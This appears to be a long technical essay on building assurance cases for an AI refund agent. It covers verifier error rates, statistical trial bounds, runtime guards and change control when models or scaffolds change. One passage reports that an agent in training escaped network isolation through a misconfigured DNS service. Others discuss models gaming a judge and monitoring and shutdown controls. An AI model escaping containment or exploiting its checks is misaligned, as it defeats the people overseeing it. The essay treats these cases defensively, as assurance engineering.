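| Staff pay more than the shop owes | Second review of large claims | 1 |
| A single payment exceeds $200 | Limit in the code | 1 |
| The customer gets too little or nothing | Judge, with code counting the days | 50 |

The first five rows are overpayments and add up to nine, one fewer than the ten at which the claim would fail. Adding them is safe even if the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never greater than the sum of their chances. The remaining margin is for hazards nobody has thought of, and there is no good way to calculate how big it should be.

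The five overpayments in the first row come from the earlier calculation for the better verifier. After three attempts, 23 in 10,000 requests end in a wrong refund. If one in five of those refunds is too high, about five customers are overpaid. The other 18 get too little, which is well within the 50 allowed.

### Contracts between the parts

Every component needs its own claim. An interface contract records what a component guarantees to the others and what it assumes about them.

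| Component and owner | Guarantee | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record (store systems team) | It includes every refund within a minute, or reports that it is out of date | Desk staff enter refunds before paying them | Monthly comparison with bank records |
| Policy text (policy manager) | The prompts and the website use the same file | Nobody publishes a change anywhere else | Automatic comparison |
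| Model (AI team) | At most one proposal in ten is wrong | The record and policy are correct, and the provider has not changed the model | Marked sample of the shop's requests |
| Amount check and judge (test team) | Together they accept at most 2% of this model's wrong proposals, and a crash counts as a rejection | New mistakes resemble those in the sample | The model's own marked mistakes, and deliberate crashes |
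| Payment code (payments team) | It pays each claim once, up to $200, to the card that paid | The payment company ignores repeated keys | Code review and simulated timeouts |
| Staff (head of customer service) | They read every request and answer within two working days | At most 60 requests arrive per day | Second review of a random sample |

The table is useful mainly for comparing its middle columns. Each assumption must either match another component's guarantee or appear in a list of assumptions about the outside world, with someone responsible for monitoring it. In the original shop, this comparison would have exposed the double payment before a customer did, because the amount check assumed a complete record and the order record could not guarantee one.

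Unlike the other contracts, the contract for the checks has a guarantee that is specific to one model, so the test team can't reuse the 2% figure for another model.

The shop also can't make promises on the model provider's behalf. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of proprietary models may update them outside the control of the people who built on them, so those people can't assume that the system they assessed will stay fixed. The shop could ask for a fixed version and notice of changes. Without that, "the provider has not changed the model" is an assumption about the outside world, and the AI team should test it regularly with the same set of requests.

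Naming owners matters more when software makes the decisions. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, observes that a colleague who approves something can face questions and sanctions, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless people have arranged for it to. Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand such systems, and asks people to state the limits of their understanding, keep evidence others can inspect, record what remains unknown, and maintain all of this as the system changes. Owners also need the power to act. Listing the test team in the table as owner of the judge's error rate does little good if the team cannot stop payments when the rate rises.

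### How the burden moves

If the model were connected directly to the payment system, it would send 1,000 wrong refunds in 10,000 requests. If a fifth of those were too high, there would be 200 overpayments, at least 20 times what the top claim permits. The amount check and the judge reduce the 200 to about five. Most of the reliability in this part of the case therefore comes from the verifier, so the case needs correspondingly good evidence about it.

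Permissions control other hazards. The model returns text and has no access to the payment system. The code with access can send money only to the card used for the purchase, and only up to $200. The case hardly needs to mention the model for these hazards, since the earlier bound on payments above $200 holds even if the model proposes one every time.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the assurance of such a safeguard into several questions. For the payment limit, the shop would first ask whether limiting single payments prevents the loss it worries about. It would then ask whether the specification captures that requirement, including the currency, and whether the code matches the specification. Finally, it would check that nothing else in the software, such as an old testing tool that can still send payments, can do harm. A proof about the comparison with 200 would only partly show that the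 code matches the specification.

Staff must meet the rest of the reliability requirement. Suppose one request in 20 is for something that cost more than $200, and the workflow code now sends all of these straight to staff. Out of 10,000 requests, staff receive these 500 plus about 29 for which the checks rejected every attempt. The hazard table allows staff one overpayment in these 529 requests, although the model may be wrong on one proposal in ten. The requests that reach staff are also the expensive ones and the ones that confused the agent. Escalating to a human therefore relies on a claim about human reliability, which in this case is quite demanding.

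Sending requests to staff when the judge fails also assumes that staff have time to review them. If the shop receives 10,000 requests in a month of 20 working days, staff normally get about 26 of the 500 that arrive each day. When the judge stops working, they get all 500, but their contract covers only 60. The case therefore needs a plan for outages, such as telling customers to expect a delay, so that staff don't start approving requests without reading them.

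### What the case still needs from the model

The most obvious remaining claim is the model's error rate. If the model were wrong on two in ten proposals instead of one in ten, and the checks still accepted 2% of its mistakes, the figure in the first row of the hazard table would rise from five to about ten. The top claim would fail even though every check worked as claimed.

The kinds of error matter too. If half of the wrong refunds were too high, instead of a fifth, the five would become about 12 without any change in accuracy. If the model's mistakes looked more plausible to the judge, and the checks accepted 20% of them, the five would become about 46. An upgrade that removed only the obvious mistakes could lower the error rate while raising the false acceptance rate.

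The calculation also assumes that a rejected request is no harder than a new one. The shop should test this by marking second and third proposals separately, and drop the retries if those proposals are much worse than first ones.

Finally, the figures for the judge rest on the assumption that neither the model nor the customer is looking for ways past it. Test results on ordinary requests are weak evidence of how the judge will handle a customer who has learned which phrases get claims approved, or a model that training has taught to get its proposals accepted. The shop can cap total refunds per account and per day to limit its losses, and can ask people to attack the agent as a test. The shop must still claim that the model does not systematically exploit the judge, which is probably the hardest claim in the case to support.

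### How many trials it takes

If an agent overpays on a share q of requests, and the requests are independent, it completes n of them without an overpayment with probability

(1 − q)^n ≈ e^(−qn).

If n representative trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be about e^(-3), or 5%.

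The earlier test of 2,000 requests without a wrong payment therefore supports a bound of 1.5 per thousand. This is not enough for the top claim, which needs about 3,000 clean trials. If testing were the only evidence, the separate claim of one payment above $200 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 trials, or three months of the shop's business. The bound on a possibly perfect check supports that claim with a few lines of code and a careful review.

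A system that only just meets its target is also unlikely to produce a clean run. At the nine overpayments per 10,000 in the hazard table, 3,000 trials would produce 2.7 on average, and the chance of seeing none is about 7%. Even an agent that overpaid on one request in 10,000 would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Allowing one failure helps a little, but the bound becomes 4.74/n, so the shop would need about 4,750 trials. The shop must choose the rule before it starts, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing until it gets a clean 3,000.

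The trials also have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 complaints make 3,000 requests, but if the model misreads one complaint, it may misread all 30 versions, so the evidence may be closer to 100 trials. Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half of the overpayments, the shop needs 6,000 clean trials instead of 3,000.

The same rule applies to single components. To show that the checks accept at most 2% of wrong proposals, the shop needs at least 150 wrong proposals, and the checks must reject every one. If the model is wrong one time in ten, collecting that many takes about 1,500 requests, and the shop cannot use invented mistakes instead.

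Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic about what a failure-free run shows. If people know nothing else about a system that has worked for n hours, the chance that it will work for another n is only about 50–50. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore rely on other evidence as well as testing. If conventional assurance has already made them 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. They also don't need to establish confidence in the whole lifetime at once. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of testing can support, and that year's experience then supports the next.

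The refund shop can use only part of this. Its payment limit is simple enough for someone to be fairly confident that it has no faults, but nobody could be that confident about the judge or the model. The shop can still use the idea of starting small. For the first month, the agent could propose refunds while staff make every payment. This would give the shop 10,000 realistic trials with no money at stake, although staff might begin to follow the agent's suggestions if they can see them.

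### Simple guards around complex machines

Engineers have put unreliable but capable components under supervision before. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs a machine while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state the simple one could not recover from. Runtime assurance is the general term for designs in which a trusted monitor watches a less trusted component and intervenes.

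These designs work only under three conditions. The simple controller must be able to keep the machine safe from any state in which it might take over. The monitor must have accurate information about that state and act early enough. The complex component must not be able to interfere with either of them. The refund agent meets the first condition easily, because withholding a payment and calling a person is almost always safe for a day or two, whereas an aircraft can't simply stop. The second condition is harder for the shop to meet, because its amount check has access only to the order record.

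*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same difficulty in self-driving cars. A guard can check each planned manoeuvre against the car's picture of the road, but machine learning produces that picture, so even a flawless guard may allow a manoeuvre that hits something the car failed to detect. One answer is a guard with its own simple sensor, such as automatic emergency braking that uses radar. Engineers can give strong assurance for such a guard if they limit the claim to, say, forward collisions on highways below 80 mph.

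Such a guard can be crude. It may brake when there is no danger, or brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough, and it may cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a third system between the main one and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The middle system, which uses a different model, classifies the object as a possible hazard and changes lanes early, so the emergency brake is not needed. Nobody can strongly assure the middle system, but in the assurance case it only has to make emergencies rarer.

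When the hazard is a large payment, the refund agent has the same three layers: the model, the judge and the limit in the code. When the hazard is a wrong reason, the last layer is missing. If the judge accepts "faulty on arrival" from a customer whose message describes something else, no simple guard catches the error afterwards. The judge itself then has to provide safety, which is a much stronger claim than the one Bloomfield and Rushby make for their middle system.

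### Splitting requirements and assuring parts alone

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Components with no safety requirement need only ordinary quality management. Engineers may split a D requirement between two components, for example by developing both to grade B, or one to grade C and the other to grade A. They may also develop one component to grade D and the other under ordinary quality management.

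The split is valid only if each component can satisfy the original safety requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers must look for shared causes of failure and still test the combination to the original grade. The payment limit could qualify for the most uneven split, which assigns the whole requirement to the code and none to the model. Developing the model and the judge to grade B each would not meet grade D, because the two tend to misread the same policies.

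The same standard provides for the "safety element out of context", a part whose supplier writes down its assumed uses and requirements. Whoever builds the part into a vehicle must confirm that those assumptions hold. A model provider could use this approach to do the safety work once for thousands of customers, but the problem that McDermid and colleagues describe with an electric motor would be worse for a model.

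A narrower version seems workable. A provider could publish how often its model miscounts days or misreads amounts in structured records of a stated length, along with the test conditions. The shop could use these figures to plan its own tests but not to replace them, because the provider's assumptions did not cover the shop's prompt, customers or judge.

### A template and a case that updates itself

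In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published a template meant to give people who write AI safety cases a common set of parts. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five, and evidence into seven families, ranging from experiments and formal methods to expert opinion and field data. The categories can overlap. They also provide templates for connecting the parts and four patterns for common problems in AI: capabilities that developers discover only after training, the lack of a known right answer, constant updates, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

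When there are no right answers to test against, the pattern is to compare the new system with the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the existing system, human or automated, was often never formally assessed either. If the refund shop's staff used to overpay on one request in 500, an agent that overpays on one in 700 is an improvement. But it still does not meet the top claim, so the shop would have to decide which standard it cares about.

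Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI-26, 2026) addresses the problem that a written assurance case goes out of date when a team releases new versions every week. Zhao replaces the document with machine-readable claims. Each claim names and describes a property, and records the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the test conditions. A cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, ties the claim to the exact file tested. Rules then combine claims about components into claims about the system, and the release software blocks any version that falls short. Zhao built a prototype and tried it on a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

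This would suit the refund shop's contracts, since the judge's 2% could be recorded with the fingerprint of the model whose mistakes produced it. The rules for combining claims need more care. In one example, Zhao combines two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and gives the pair the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative choice. That isn't always conservative. If the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, it succeeds 40% of the time.

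In another example, "truthful" depends on accurate data and on retrieving the right documents. Both are necessary, but a model can misread an accurate document, as the refund model might misread a correct policy. If the release software treats the two checks as sufficient, it will approve a system whose answers nobody has tested. Automation keeps a case up to date, but it cannot verify that the argument is sound. Lee and colleagues' template helps more with that because it requires authors to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

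### What OpenAI argues about its own models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports that in other industries, the developer typically writes the safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide. Frontier AI companies have been moving slowly towards this practice. Feakins and colleagues had to build their own case study on deceptive models and weapons of mass destruction from what they call theoretical "sketches".

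OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI described that as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to analyse with the rigour applied to aircraft.

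OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company handles a model from training to release. A detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or cancel a release. OpenAI is therefore reviewing a system, which consists of a model in a particular environment with particular controls, even though it usually talks about managing models.

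During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so isolation provides less protection. The safety case then relies more on alignment, along with monitoring and classifiers that block dangerous requests. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious accounts.

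On 20 September, during the research stage, an agent in training used a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot, so the claim that training had no internet access was false. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person started investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking, and work now stops automatically when the monitor detects a connection. A central control system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If that system becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops too. The refund agent's judge should have the same default.

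The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order, so the figure excludes the time people take to decide. To cover that time, a safety case would need a separate claim about the monitor or the person watching it, as the refund shop needs one about its staff.

Independent review is still fairly limited. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outside testers examine the most capable models before public release. The refund agent's assurance case relies as much as possible on the scaffold rather than the model. OpenAI's argument relies more on the model and less on the scaffold as public release approaches, so outsiders would most need to see the evidence for alignment at the last stage.

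## What changes when a model or scaffold is replaced or removed

An assurance case describes one version of a system, but providers release new models every few months, and engineers keep editing the software around them. Repeating every test after every change would be impractical for the refund shop, but some of its old results may no longer hold.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts a record of good past use only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those in the record. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, argue that this neglects useful evidence. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less relevant it has become.

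The table gives a rough answer for the refund agent.

| Change | What the shop can keep | What it must measure again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, same scaffold | Reviews and direct tests of the payment limit and the payment code | The model's error rate, the share of its mistakes that the checks accept, and the overpayment rate |
| Same model, new scaffold | Tests of what the model can do, and reviews of code that stays the same | The error rate with the new prompt, and anything that depends on new code |
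| A check removed after an upgrade | The log of the new model's proposals | How many mistakes now get through |
| No scaffold | Tests of the bare model | Every failure rate |

### A new model under the old scaffold

Replacing the model leaves the evidence for the payment limit valid but invalidates the judge's measured false acceptance rate, even if the judge is unchanged.

The best evidence for this comes from programming. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the more accurate a model was, the larger the share of its mistakes that the original tests accepted (a rank correlation of 0.97). The rates mentioned earlier, 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, are the two ends of the range. Ten models on MBPP showed nearly the same pattern. A likely explanation is that a weak model's wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fail only in rare cases that the tests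 leave out.

This and the earlier finding by Stroebl and colleagues, that accepted programs from weaker models are wrong more often, can both be true because the two rates have different denominators. Iyengar's is a share of the wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues' is a share of the accepted ones, so it also depends on how many mistakes the model made.

Suppose the tests accept every right program, and that the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 90%. Of 1,000 programs from the weak model, the tests accept 50 that are right and about 14 that are wrong, so 22% of the accepted programs are wrong. Of 1,000 from the strong model, they accept 900 that are right and 31 that are wrong, so 3.3% are wrong. The strong model's accepted programs are much more trustworthy, even though its wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass the tests.

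The gain is smaller when the two models are closer in ability, and it can disappear. Suppose the shop buys a model that is right on 95% of proposals instead of 90%, but its mistakes are more plausible, so the checks accept 45% of them instead of 20%. The checks still accept 95% of right proposals, and the figures in this table are for one attempt per request.

| Per 10,000 requests (illustrative) | Paid correctly | Paid wrongly | Sent to staff | Wrong share of payments |
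|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with checks | 8,550 | 200 | 1,250 | 2.3% |
| New model with checks | 9,025 | 225 | 750 | 2.4% |
| New model without checks | 9,500 | 500 | 0 | 5.0% |

The new model makes half as many mistakes, but the agent pays slightly more wrong refunds. If the shop had assumed that the checks would still accept 20% of the model's mistakes, it would have predicted that only 1.1% of payments would be wrong. The upgrade lowers the share of wrong payments only if the checks accept less than about 42% of the new model's mistakes. The numbers managers see every day still all improve, because more customers get their money at once and the staff queue shrinks by 40%.

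If a verifier gives scores, the shop may be able to correct for a change of model by adjusting the pass mark. Iyengar studied 19 reward models, networks that score answers, on mathematics problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the pass mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. The larger model had been getting higher scores for all its answers, right and wrong. Pass/fail tests and judges that output only "yes" or "no" have no pass mark to adjust. The shop could ask its judge for a score instead, but it would need marked proposals from the new model to set the pass mark.

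This measurement also takes more work when the model is better. Fifty wrong proposals are enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 45% from one of 20%. The old model produced that many in about 500 requests, but the new one takes about 1,000, all of which staff have to mark.

Other problems with an old scaffold are easier to notice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* advises developers to adjust their time limits before switching, because a single request on a hard task can run for many minutes. It also warns that instructions in old prompts to write out internal reasoning can make Claude Fable 5 refuse. Systems with a fallback then pass the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a team might think it was testing the new model when the old one was answering some requests. OpenAI also told developers not to treat GPT-5.5 as a drop-in replacement for its predecessors.

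### What the old system's record is worth

Engineers in other industries often replace software with a version they think is better, and regulators accept arguments that compare the two versions. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how strong an argument such a comparison can support.

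They assume that each system has a fixed but unknown probability of failing on a demand, that test demands are independent and typical of real use, and that both systems do the same job in the same environment. The assessors then state two beliefs:

- With confidence 1 − α, the old system's failure probability is at most p_A.
- With confidence c, the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.

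Ordinary Bayesian inference would require a complete probability distribution over every possible pair of failure rates, which nobody can justify. Littlewood and colleagues consider all the distributions that fit the two beliefs, and use the one that makes the new system look worst after the tests. Before any tests, if c is greater than α, the worst expected failure probability is

1 − (c − α)(1 − p_A).

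Both beliefs are true with probability at least c − α, and in that case the new system fails on at most a share p_A of demands. Otherwise, the calculation assumes that it fails on every demand.

Suppose the shop is 99% sure that its old agent overpays on at most one request in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new agent is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the results for these values:

| Test requests without a failure | Worst-case expected failure rate |
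|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The untested figure is very high because it allows for an agent that overpays every customer. Ten requests without a failure almost rule that out. Beyond 1,000 requests, the bound hardly moves. It can never fall below 0.1%, because the stated beliefs are consistent with an old system that fails exactly once in 1,000 requests and a new one that is exactly as good. The worst-case distribution gives no weight to a lower failure rate, so further tests cannot shift any weight to one.

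The assessors can get below this floor by making a stronger claim about the old system. If they also give it a 50% chance of being perfect, the bound after 10,000 demands without a failure is about four in 100,000, and it keeps falling with more such tests. The shop could make this argument about the code for its payment limit, but not about the whole agent, because staff have already seen the agent overpay.

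Littlewood and colleagues also found that using the full distribution of the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new system becomes optimistic once testing begins, even if assessors are certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system fails on average about once in 1,000 demands. After the new system has handled 100,000 demands without failure, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the worst case is about 26 in a million. The difference arises because an improvement might turn a terrible system into a mediocre one, whose faults take much longer to show up in tests.

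A longer record for the old system doesn't always increase confidence in the new one. Using figures for a self-driving car, Salako and colleagues found that confidence in the new version peaked when the old one had driven about 500 million miles without a fatal accident, then fell as the accident-free miles increased further. Such a long record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, and the assessors' stated beliefs did not rule out a bad successor to such a version.

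Much therefore depends on c, the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had estimated it. Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar changes have made things worse, so if two of the shop's last 20 model changes had raised the overpayment rate, c might be 0.9. A value of 0.9 may be too low to be much use. In one example with that value, the new system needed 100,000 failure-free demands to support a claim, while a standard calculation that ignores the old system required only about 40,000.

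A provider's benchmark scores are weak evidence for a high c. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a component can be more reliable by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification does not describe what the system needs. The shop's invented upgrade is an example. The new model proposes the right refund more often, but the shop also needed the model's mistakes to be easy to catch.

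### An old model under a new scaffold

For a model, a new scaffold is a new environment, and Littlewood and colleagues expect their mathematics to apply to a change of environment too. They would replace the belief that the new system is no worse with the belief that the new environment is no more demanding. As a warning, they cite the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, produced values that the old software could not handle, and the rocket was lost.

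Evidence about what the model can do mostly still holds after the scaffold changes. If the model could read a refund policy correctly before, it still can. But changing a single line of the prompt may change how often it does so, as the Claude Code decline showed, so the shop has to measure the error rate again.

Settings that suited the old scaffold may also be wrong for the new one. For example, Iyengar's coding agent did better without its verifier when it had only one attempt, but it did best with a lenient pass mark at two attempts and a stricter one at four or more. Keeping the same pass mark throughout was 2.6 percentage points worse on average than using the best choice for each number of attempts. A team that raises its retry limit should recheck the verifier, even if neither the model nor the verifier has changed.

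Adding a check is the change that is easiest to justify as an improvement. Salako and colleagues consider a safety system to which engineers add an independent monitor that can also trigger the safe action. The new system fails only when both the original system and the monitor fail, so its failure rate cannot be higher than the original's. Some doubt remains because added safety equipment has occasionally introduced new faults.

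This argument applies to the refund agent only if rejected proposals go straight to staff. If they go back to the model for revision, the model can change a correct proposal into a wrong one, and the shop might make a wrong payment that the old agent would not have made.

### A check removed because the model improved

Removing a check reverses the subset argument. Every wrong payment that got through before can still get through, along with those the check stopped, so the old record becomes an optimistic estimate of reliability. Removing parts is still often sensible. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model can't do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

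Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, tended to finish long tasks early as it approached the apparent limit of its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. To deal with this, Anthropic cleared the context and gave a fresh agent a written handover. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, and the resets had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. A similar tendency returned in a later model, Claude Fable 5, which occasionally offers to stop and hand over in very long sessions, most often when the scaffold displays a countdown of the remaining context. A team that removes a fix should therefore keep the test that first showed the need for it.

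Other parts of the same scaffold also became outdated. It used three agents to build whole applications: one planned, one wrote the code, and one tested the result as a user would. With Opus 4.5, the coding agent worked on one feature at a time, and the tester graded each one. The full scaffold cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but in the main comparison the single agent produced a game maker whose games did not respond to the player.

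When Opus 4.6 arrived, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into features and moved the tester to the end of the job. The model worked coherently for more than two hours without the division. The tester was now a waste of money on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but on harder ones it still found serious gaps, including a music program whose record button did nothing. Its value depended on the difficulty of the task, so an average over all tasks would have been a poor guide to whether to keep it.

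Instructions written for an older model can hinder a newer one. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some rules conflicted with each other or with users' requests, and examples of how to use a tool discouraged the models from trying other approaches. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal tests and cut costs by 33–67%. Repeating an instruction such as "ask first" could make the model seek approval for harmless steps.

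These results are convincing evidence about ordinary work but much weaker about rare accidents. Anthropic had written some of its strict rules to prevent worst cases, such as deleted files. If a rule prevents one disaster in 10,000 tasks, a test of 500 tasks without it has only about a 5% chance of including a disaster. The test would therefore probably show "no measurable loss" even if the rule still mattered.

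Whether a part of the scaffold is still needed after the model improves depends on what the part is for. Context resets made up for a weakness in the model, so they were no longer needed once that weakness was gone. The reason for limiting an agent's authority does not depend on the model being weak. When Anthropic designed its managed agents, it put access tokens where code written by the model could not reach them. It decided against relying on narrow token permissions because that would have assumed the model could do little harm with a limited token. The shop's $200 limit is the same sort of safeguard, so a better model is no reason to remove it.

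The checks on the reason and the amount are closer to the middle, because they exist partly to catch mistakes that a better model makes less often. For every 10,000 requests with the new model, the checks stop 275 of 500 wrong payments and send 475 correct proposals to staff for review. If a wrong payment costs $80 and a staff review costs $5, the checks prevent $22,000 of losses and waste about $2,400 of staff time. Ignoring the cost of running them, the checks pay for themselves until the model is right about 99.4% of the time, as long as they keep catching the same share of its mistakes.

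A check can also move from the scaffold into the model. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to do the planning, checking and recovery that scaffolds used to handle. The model still performs these steps, but the operator can no longer test the check separately or log what it rejected. In its advice for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says a separate verifier with a fresh context tends to do better than a model criticising its own work.

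### The model with no scaffold

The shop's refund agent could end up running without its scaffold, even though nobody there would choose that. During an outage, an employee might paste a complaint into a chat window and pay whatever the model recommends. The chat window is a kind of scaffold, but it has no order record, payment limit or log.

Tests of the bare model still apply, so the shop still knows the model can interpret a refund policy. The 95% figure does not carry over, because the shop measured it with the order and the policy in the prompt. Even if the model's proposals stayed as good, the chance of a payment above $200 would rise more than 800-fold, from the earlier bound of six in 100,000 to one in 20.

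When a scaffold's checks are replaced or removed, the whole agent's clean record is misleading evidence about the model, because the checks may have caught every error. The log of what the model proposed before the checks is better evidence, but only for the prompt the agent was using.

Some protection may remain after the scaffold is removed if people reach the model through its provider. OpenAI runs classifiers for cybersecurity and biology misuse on GPT-5.6 as it generates text, and can pause or block an answer. These classifiers would not detect a wrong refund, and someone who downloads a model's weights does not get even this protection. Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability remains fully valid without the scaffold.

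### Change control

Change control means deciding in advance who may change a system, what they must test first, and how they can undo it. The first step is knowing which version is running. OpenAI's name "gpt-5.6", for example, is an alias that directs requests to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. If a provider pointed an alias at a different model, the refund agent would change without anyone at the shop editing anything. The shop should therefore pin the model, which means requesting an exact version and keeping it until someone approves a change. It should also pin the judge, both prompts and the policy file, and each payment record should list the versions that produced it. Pinning can delay a model change but not prevent it, because providers eventually retire old models.

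Anthropic built its managed agents around a few stable interfaces because these make parts easy to swap. But an interface guarantees only that a new part will fit, and is no evidence of how often the part will be wrong.

Regression tests are a fixed set of cases that a team reruns after every change to find what broke. OpenAI advises starting from a prompt and tools that already work, removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerunning the same tests. Anthropic's first attempt to simplify the application builder removed many parts at once, and the engineers could neither match the old results nor tell which missing part caused the problem. The shop's set should include its past accidents, such as the mistyped 14 days and the swapped order number. It also needs fresh requests, because a new model may fail where the old one never did.

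In shadow running, the new version receives real requests and the shop records what it would have paid, but only the old version sends money. Staff need to check only the requests where the outcomes differ, since a mistake that both versions make adds equally to both totals. Suppose outcomes differ on 1,500 of a month's 10,000 requests. On 90 of these, only the old version pays wrongly, and on 115 only the new one would. The new version would then make 25 more wrong payments a month, as in the earlier table, but even after a month a difference of that size could be chance.

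Shadow running also misses errors that both versions make, so it can show which version is better but not whether either is good enough. Iyengar's planning method, which used a small set of marked examples to choose how to spend a computing budget, has the same limitation. On one benchmark, its predicted success rates were off by as much as 11 percentage points on average, but its choices came within 0.54 points of the best available because most of the error was common to all the options. The shop can use shadow running to choose a version, but it still needs to test that version to support its claim of fewer than one overpayment per thousand requests.

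If the new version does well in shadow, the shop can give it 1% of real requests, then more. If something goes wrong, the shop has to roll back the model, prompts and pass marks as a set, because they were tested together. Rollback can cause problems for conversations already under way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* explains that the service drops the model's stored reasoning after certain mid-conversation changes of model, including downgrades, and that answers may get worse. The shop could finish those conversations on the new version if that is safe, or pass them to staff. Rollback can't recover money already paid out, which is the main reason to start with 1%.

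Some changes also create new legal duties or need a regulator's approval, which can delay even a clear improvement. The United States has a partial solution for medical devices. Since a December 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the specific changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, the results each must achieve, and the risks they might bring. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

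The shop could write a similar plan. The plan might let the AI team install a newer model from the same provider if the checks accept no more than 2% of at least 150 newly marked mistakes and a month of shadow running shows no increase in overpayments. It would not cover raising the $200 limit or removing the judge, however good the new model was.

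## Who is accountable for which part

The shop can hold its own AI team to a change plan, but not the companies it buys from. Suppose the shop now buys a scaffold instead of building its own, so that four companies have a part in every refund. A model provider trains the first model. A verifier supplier runs the judging model as an online service. An integrator connects the two with workflow code and sells them as a finished refund agent. The shop is the deployer, the company that puts the agent to use.

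A company can be accountable in three senses. It is answerable if someone is entitled to an explanation from it, liable if a court or regulator can make it pay, and able to prevent a harm if it has both the information and the power to stop it. A company can easily be accountable in one sense but not the others.

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, but in 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The airline was responsible for the information on its website, so the tribunal did not have to find out who had built the chatbot or who could have corrected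 it.

### One wrong refund and four companies

A customer writes that she doesn't like the sound of her headphones and wants her money back. The shop's policy doesn't allow refunds for that reason. But on Monday the model provider redirected the model's name to a newer version, and this version misclassifies her message as a report of faulty sound and proposes an $80 refund. The amount is within the limit. The judging service would have rejected the reason, but it is overloaded and doesn't reply. The integrator's code treats a missing reply as approval, so the shop pays. The shop's dashboard has shown almost no rejections since Monday, and nobody has looked at it.

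| Company | What it could have known | What it could have done | Records it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
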